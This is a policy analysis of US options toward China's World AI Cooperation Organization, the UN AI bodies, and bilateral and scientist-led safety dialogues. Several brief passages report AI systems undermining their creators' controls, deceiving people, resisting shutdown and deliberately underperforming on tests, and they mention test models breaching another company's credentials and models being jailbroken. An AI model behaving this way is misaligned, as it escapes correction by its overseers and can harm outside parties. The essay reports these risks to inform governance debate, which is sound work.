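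It is fairly clear that governments mainly want capacity-building from AI diplomacy. Before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits WAICO's priorities, which SESEC lists as capacity-building, a platform to match supply with demand, and support for the UN.

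Individual governments have been vaguer. Ethiopia's innovation ministry said that signing reflected its commitment to AI and would strengthen its digital partnerships (Addamah, 2026, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*). David Gowu, who heads an African association of technology professionals, was more specific, telling IT Edge News that African countries should build their own AI capacity and help write standards instead of adopting other people's. If WAICO mainly passes on Chinese standards, it will disappoint supporters like him.

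China has delivered a good deal to developing countries, but hardly any of it through WAICO. Participants in the Brookings dialogue suggested that China's capacity-building had come more from releasing open models than from diplomatic commitments. The $22 billion in infrastructure also predates the organisation, and countries did not have to sign anything in Shanghai to get the models or the infrastructure. Reports differ on what new support Xi offered in July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes his 5,000 training places as 5,000 research projects, with training as an addition.

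The matching platform, which would introduce buyers of AI technology to sellers, could matter more than either. Most members have little AI technology to sell and China has a lot, so the platform would largely be a sales channel for Chinese companies. That should worry American exporters, but the US would not stop it by staying out and might not stop it by joining.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

A country's signature on an agreement can reveal little about its loyalties. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in late June 2026. On 2 July it appeared among the members of the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of national leaders, company executives and UN officials. Two weeks later its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

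The ministry gives no motive, but Kazakhstan's reasoning is easy to infer. Joining both lets it benefit from whichever side eventually delivers. Pax Silica is non-binding and WAICO is open to every state, so neither prevented Kazakhstan from joining the other. Four of its five neighbours, including Russia and China, also signed in Shanghai. The American offer was limited. The first Pax Silica funding notice lists three expected agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama, and several participants in the Brookings dialogue asked what the coalition had to offer without a public plan.

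Staying in WAICO becomes a serious problem for a country only if Washington carries out the threat in its draft letter. El-Taher (2026), in *US preparing AI ultimatum for 35 nations*, notes that a forced choice could affect countries' access to advanced chips, investment, data centres and markets. But leaving WAICO would offend Kazakhstan's two largest neighbours, so Kazakhstan might stay despite an ultimatum. A signatory can also delay ratification, which lets it remain on the list of signatories while committing to very little.

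Other countries have hedged too. Brazil and Kenya were guests at the G7 summit in France in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. The China-Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027, which Wang quotes, is some evidence of firmer loyalty, because in it the African side is ready to give China "firm support" on its core interests. But that plan covers far more than AI, and African governments agreed to it before WAICO existed. China has won goodwill and many signatures, and so far it has not had to ask most of the signatories to give up anything American.

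### What an American signature would be worth

Nobody can test directly whether US participation would legitimise WAICO, but an American presence clearly has value. Participants in the Brookings dialogue agreed that US engagement in any multilateral forum would improve its chances of progress. This is usually an argument for engaging, but it also helps the opponents, because if an American signature is worth that much to an organisation with no Western members, the US should not give it without getting something in return.

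In return for joining the World AI Cooperation Organization, the US would get one vote among dozens and no veto. It would owe annual contributions and have to give at least a year's notice to withdraw. That is a poor bargain when the US president can already negotiate with Xi in person without joining. SESEC reports that the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state. Observer status would commit the US to much less, and American officials could follow the work on standards without endorsing it, though China could still publicize their presence in Shanghai.

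The legitimacy argument is weaker against other kinds of engagement, and its supporters in Washington do not always distinguish between them. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told an April hearing on chip smuggling and stolen technology that the US must keep "a decisive lead in the AI race", the Washington Examiner reports. That is a reason to avoid any cooperation that would help Chinese labs catch up, which could include joint research under WAICO, but not a reason to avoid exchanging warnings.

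Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont takes nearly the opposite view. Later that month he held a panel at the Capitol on AI's "existential threat" and the need for international cooperation. Two Chinese experts appeared by video: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The Washington Post's editorial board called his idea of cooperation dangerous. Bessent accused him of inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI, and wrote that the real threat to safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

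This argument doesn't fit the panel well, because neither guest could commit Beijing to anything and Sanders could not commit Washington. The critics' better point is that both guests help with China's governance diplomacy, and Wong and Fedasiuk treat the guests' appearance on the panel as part of it. But a senator who hears from them can give less weight to what they say.

About two weeks later, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". According to Fudan University, he said the US could talk because "we are in the lead". He had evidently objected to China setting the standard, or to Sanders doing the talking, and not to dialogue itself.

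A tougher objection to official talks comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) doubts that guardrails would constrain China if nobody can verify or enforce them, and wants the US to judge summits by what China does afterwards. He points to slow soybean purchases and a troubled Boeing order after the May summit. Trade deals are only a rough guide to whether Beijing would pass on a warning about a dangerous model, which would require little of it. But his test is fair for WAICO, where China has not yet promised the US any concrete action.

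### Should democracies secure a lead first?

Some leaders of American AI companies argue that democracies should get well ahead of China before they bargain with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this an "entente strategy" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan is for allied countries to develop AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to keep up. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

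Anthropic returned to the theme in May 2026. While Trump was in Beijing, it published a paper on two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, warning that Chinese labs could cut the American lead to a few months by exploiting gaps in export controls, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. OpenAI used similar language in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and said it wanted AI "built on democratic principles" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's AI.

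Amodei's plan includes an offer to authoritarian governments, but it comes late and on terms Beijing would never accept, since the Party would have to give up its monopoly on power. Bessent's version leaves more room for engagement. He thinks China is interested in guardrails because the US is ahead, so the US can talk and compete at the same time.

Waiting for a larger lead is a problem because nobody has said how large a lead is enough. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said leading Chinese models were only months behind Western ones, and in March the best American model was 2.7% ahead on Arena, a widely used ranking. The US can negotiate now if a lead of a few months is enough, but it may never start if it needs to be years ahead.

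The companies also have an interest in the argument. The news outlet Transformer reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which if anything makes its criticism of the two companies more credible.

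Its central objection is that the race is partly imaginary and that talking about it makes cooperation harder. China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power to pursue it. However, several Chinese company heads say they are pursuing AGI.

The evidence that race talk damages cooperation is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is believable, but hard for outsiders to measure. Race talk has not ruled out cooperation altogether, since the same White House agreed to the Super Intelligence Dialogue fourteen months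 after publishing the plan.

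## What is the case for engaging, and in which forum?

Supporters of engagement argue that the US can't protect itself from some AI risks unless China acts too, and that other countries will write rules that ignore American interests if no Americans take part. These arguments support engaging in different forums. The first is mainly a reason to talk to Beijing, because the two countries have most of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The US has about 75% and China about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. The second is a reason to take part in the UN and standards bodies, and perhaps to send an observer to Shanghai.

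### Risks that one country can't manage

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software, and a criminal gang in a third country downloads it. American law may not reach the company or the gang, and nobody can recall the model. In April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists warned that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states used to have. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement, in which they say the US and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate a response.

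Biological weapons raise a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against the sequences of dangerous pathogens, but a terrorist turned away by one company can try a less careful one abroad. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a "small but genuine possibility" that the US and China will agree on such screening, since neither wants a private group to build a bioweapon.

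Accidents can cross borders too. One participant in the July Brookings dialogue raised a recent case in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would matter if such a test breached a Chinese company.

The most disputed of these risks is loss of control, in which developers cannot stop an AI system from pursuing aims they did not intend. Scientists disagree about how likely this is, but a country that restrains only its own labs would still be exposed to the risk from labs in other countries.

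All these risks support bilateral talks, with unofficial dialogue to prepare them. DNA screening would eventually need a wider forum, because other countries also make synthetic DNA. None of these risks is a strong reason to join WAICO, where China is the only leading frontier developer among the signatories.

The argument about rules is clearest for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An American company that sells agents in Indonesia will want them to work with local payment systems and other companies' agents, so it needs compatible standards. Participants in the Brookings dialogue thought the US and China might diverge on these standards. At a UN summit in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, and whoever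 designs the tests has considerable influence over which models pass.

This is a good reason to send American engineers to the meetings where countries adopt standards. It is also a reason to observe WAICO, in case it starts writing standards. It would be a reason to join only if WAICO's standards began to shape markets that American companies care about.

### What the scientists have asked for

The best-known Track II effort on these risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group has met five times. IDAIS says its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

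At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI developers should never cross, such as building systems that copy themselves without human approval or help people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they turned to how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three main requests:

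- Each country should set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports and "tripwires".
- Developers whose models pass certain capability thresholds should have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe, before they deploy it. Independent auditors would check it.
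- Governments and philanthropists should pay for research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about its models.

The third request addresses Harding's objection that nobody can verify guardrails. The scientists suggested audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips that could confirm a large training run without revealing the model. But they presented these as research goals, so governments could not simply have adopted them in 2024.

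In Shanghai in July 2025, the group focused on deception. Its members said that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require developers to test and monitor advanced models, to agree on red lines that others could verify, and to support research into systems that are safe by design.

Governments and companies have reason to listen to some of the people who signed these statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed both. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, signed in Venice. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists a co-founder of the Chinese lab Stepfun and Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI institute, among the Shanghai signatories.

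The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced the warning about hacking and made more immediate requests than the Venice meeting. The scientists asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. They also called for mandatory DNA screening, and for developers of open-weight models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from their training data. Bessent said in May that the US and China would work on keeping advanced models from non-state groups, so the scientists' and governments' aims now overlap on that subject.

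It is hard to tell how much effect the dialogues have had. The scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic the first time. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

A clearer sign of influence is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who have all taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls CnAISDA's creation a significant victory for a group in China that had long warned of catastrophic risks, and evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. But its influence on Chinese policy was still unclear.

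### What Chinese scholars say

Chinese scholars describe WAICO in different ways. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, defended it in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. He called the idea that China was using technical assistance to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy", and was sure that China would welcome American help with capacity-building.

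Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations at Shanghai International Studies University, was franker about what China stands to gain. He expects WAICO to give Chinese companies a "first-mover advantage" in new markets and sees AI cooperation as a possible new phase of the Belt and Road. He also warned that it could increase friction with Pax Silica, fragment regulation and pressure developing countries to choose a side. American critics make much the same points, but Hao treats the commercial gains as a benefit.

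Several prominent Chinese scientists describe AI's risks much as their most worried Western colleagues do. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng's view that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are not a representative sample. *Special Edition*, from the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI, includes a similar warning from Zheng Nanning, who briefed China's Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

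Most of these people have ties to the state. Xue has chaired a government committee of experts on AI governance. Fu Ying, who signed both the Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former vice foreign minister. Zeng works at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Tsinghua is a public university. These ties make them good channels to officials but unlikely to attack a project that Xi launched in person. An American official should therefore give more weight to their technical warnings, some of which are awkward for Chinese companies, than to their praise of WAICO.

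### Is China a credible partner on safety?

Chinese companies have made many safety promises and have a poor record of keeping them. In May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

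In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic commitments. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), these closely resemble the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures to keep them secure.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly, but some Western companies had at least published frameworks. When Chinese companies renewed the domestic pledges in July 2025, DeepSeek did not take part.

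The best Chinese work came from Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing. That month, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the lab also published the results of its own tests. This shows that Chinese researchers can do this kind of work, but the lab cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek do the same.

There were some signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI reported in September that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had released its latest model, GLM-5.3, in stages, and in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. But its monitoring of frontier models found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, notes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026)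 that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. These assessments measure how safe the models are, not whether companies kept their word, but together they give little reason to rely on voluntary pledges.

The Chinese government has become more vocal about AI risks. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about "loss of control" of AI, which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. In September, a Chinese standards committee described models that resist shutdown or deliberately underperform on tests. Arcesati still doubts that Chinese leaders worry about the same things as Western safety researchers, since "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. In the same DigiChina *Forum* collection, Xiaomeng Lu of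 the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

Critics cited by ChinaFile's contributors add that Beijing has long been deceptive in arms control and would use the talks to complain about export controls, as it did in Geneva in 2024.

A narrow agreement can work even if China is not trustworthy in general. China would protect itself by keeping an agreement to stop private groups from using AI for hacking or bioweapons. Its officials tried and failed to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking, which suggests that they fear AI-enabled attacks on their own country. But China would have much more to gain from breaking a promise to slow down its best labs, so the US should not accept such a promise without verification.

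Chinese officials could also question American reliability. The US framework for testing frontier models before release is voluntary. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, an article in the newsletter Equitable Futures and a weak source, reports that the US declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which China, Britain and the EU supported.

### The UN and WAICO

The UN has created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel, which has 40 members and a three-year mandate, assesses the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The US opposed the panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay voting against.

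The US attended the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The panel covered safety and security as well as development in its first report, and the panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The panel is therefore a poor example of the "centralized control" that Kratsios fears.

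Supporters of WAICO say it complements this work, and cite Guterres's "natural development" remark. But in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) also told his Shanghai audience that every nation needs a seat at the table and that the Global Dialogue had built that table. He asked for support for a planned global fund and for a UN network of AI training centres, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. WAICO could supply both with money and teachers, or compete with them for the same students.

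Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, thinks China is building parallel institutions. In CEIAS's collection, he argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing forum, because members that get used to China's approach can promote it elsewhere. Blablová similarly expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency" for its positions at the UN. On this view, WAICO would strengthen China inside the UN without weakening the UN itself.

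Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. So far, I think that description is more accurate than calling it a rival to the UN.

Either way, the US does not need to join WAICO to answer it. The US could support training through the UN, where it has already co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building. Countries that signed in Shanghai would also see what Americans offer there.

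The UN is limited as a forum because its 193 members rarely agree on anything specific, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Brookings dialogue doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes harm.

| Form of engagement | What it suits | Main limit |
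|---|---|---|
| Joining WAICO | Influence over its standards and training | One vote, no veto, annual contributions |
| Observing WAICO | Early knowledge of draft standards | No vote, and China can publicise the visit |
| UN negotiations | Common approaches to testing, training for poorer countries | Slow, with general texts |
| Bilateral talks | Incident warnings, hacking, biological misuse | Disputes over trade or Taiwan can stop them |
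| Track II | Research on testing and verification | Participants cannot commit governments |

### How Britain and the EU do it

Britain and the EU already separate these forms of engagement. In 2023 the British government invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from some Conservative politicians. China joined the first day and signed the declaration, which gave a shared account of the risks. Britain kept the more sensitive work for the second day, when a smaller group of allied governments and companies, without China, agreed on testing models before release.

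The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists Britain and the European Commission among the founders of the network, which the US launched without China. Yet the Royal Society in London hosted the April 2026 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and an Oxford University group helped organise it.

European governments also attend meetings in Shanghai. Germany took part in an intergovernmental meeting there in July 2025, when China was seeking support for WAICO. But neither Britain nor any EU member has signed the treaty, and the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026. At the Global Dialogue two weeks later, the EU's representative called for a credible and independent scientific baseline. The panel that the US voted against is supposed to provide roughly that.

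The European approach has produced no binding Chinese commitment. It has also done very little harm, and nobody seems to have mistaken Britain's invitation to China for an endorsement of Chinese censorship.

### Who would do the talking?

Even if both governments want to talk, they may struggle to send the right people. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack political authority, and those who have it lack the expertise.

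In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from five big developers. But in June 2026 Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of new arrangements for early access to frontier models, and gave the center's parent agency only a consultative role. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. In talks with China, an American evaluator could explain exactly how a model fails but would have no power to agree on a response, while Treasury Secretary Bessent could agree to one that no evaluator could carry out.

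This is a serious problem, but governments have solved a similar one before. In the summer of 1958, American, British, Soviet and other experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Their governments sent them but left the decision about a ban to diplomats. In about seven weeks the experts agreed on a design for a monitoring network, and test-ban negotiations began that October. The diplomats did not reach a treaty until 1963, and it did not ban underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

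American and Chinese evaluators could start with a similarly limited task, such as defining which incidents should trigger a warning. They would not have to exchange models or reveal how their best systems work. Bessent and a Chinese official of similar rank would have to decide beforehand what the evaluators may share, and would have to promise to consider the evaluators' proposals.
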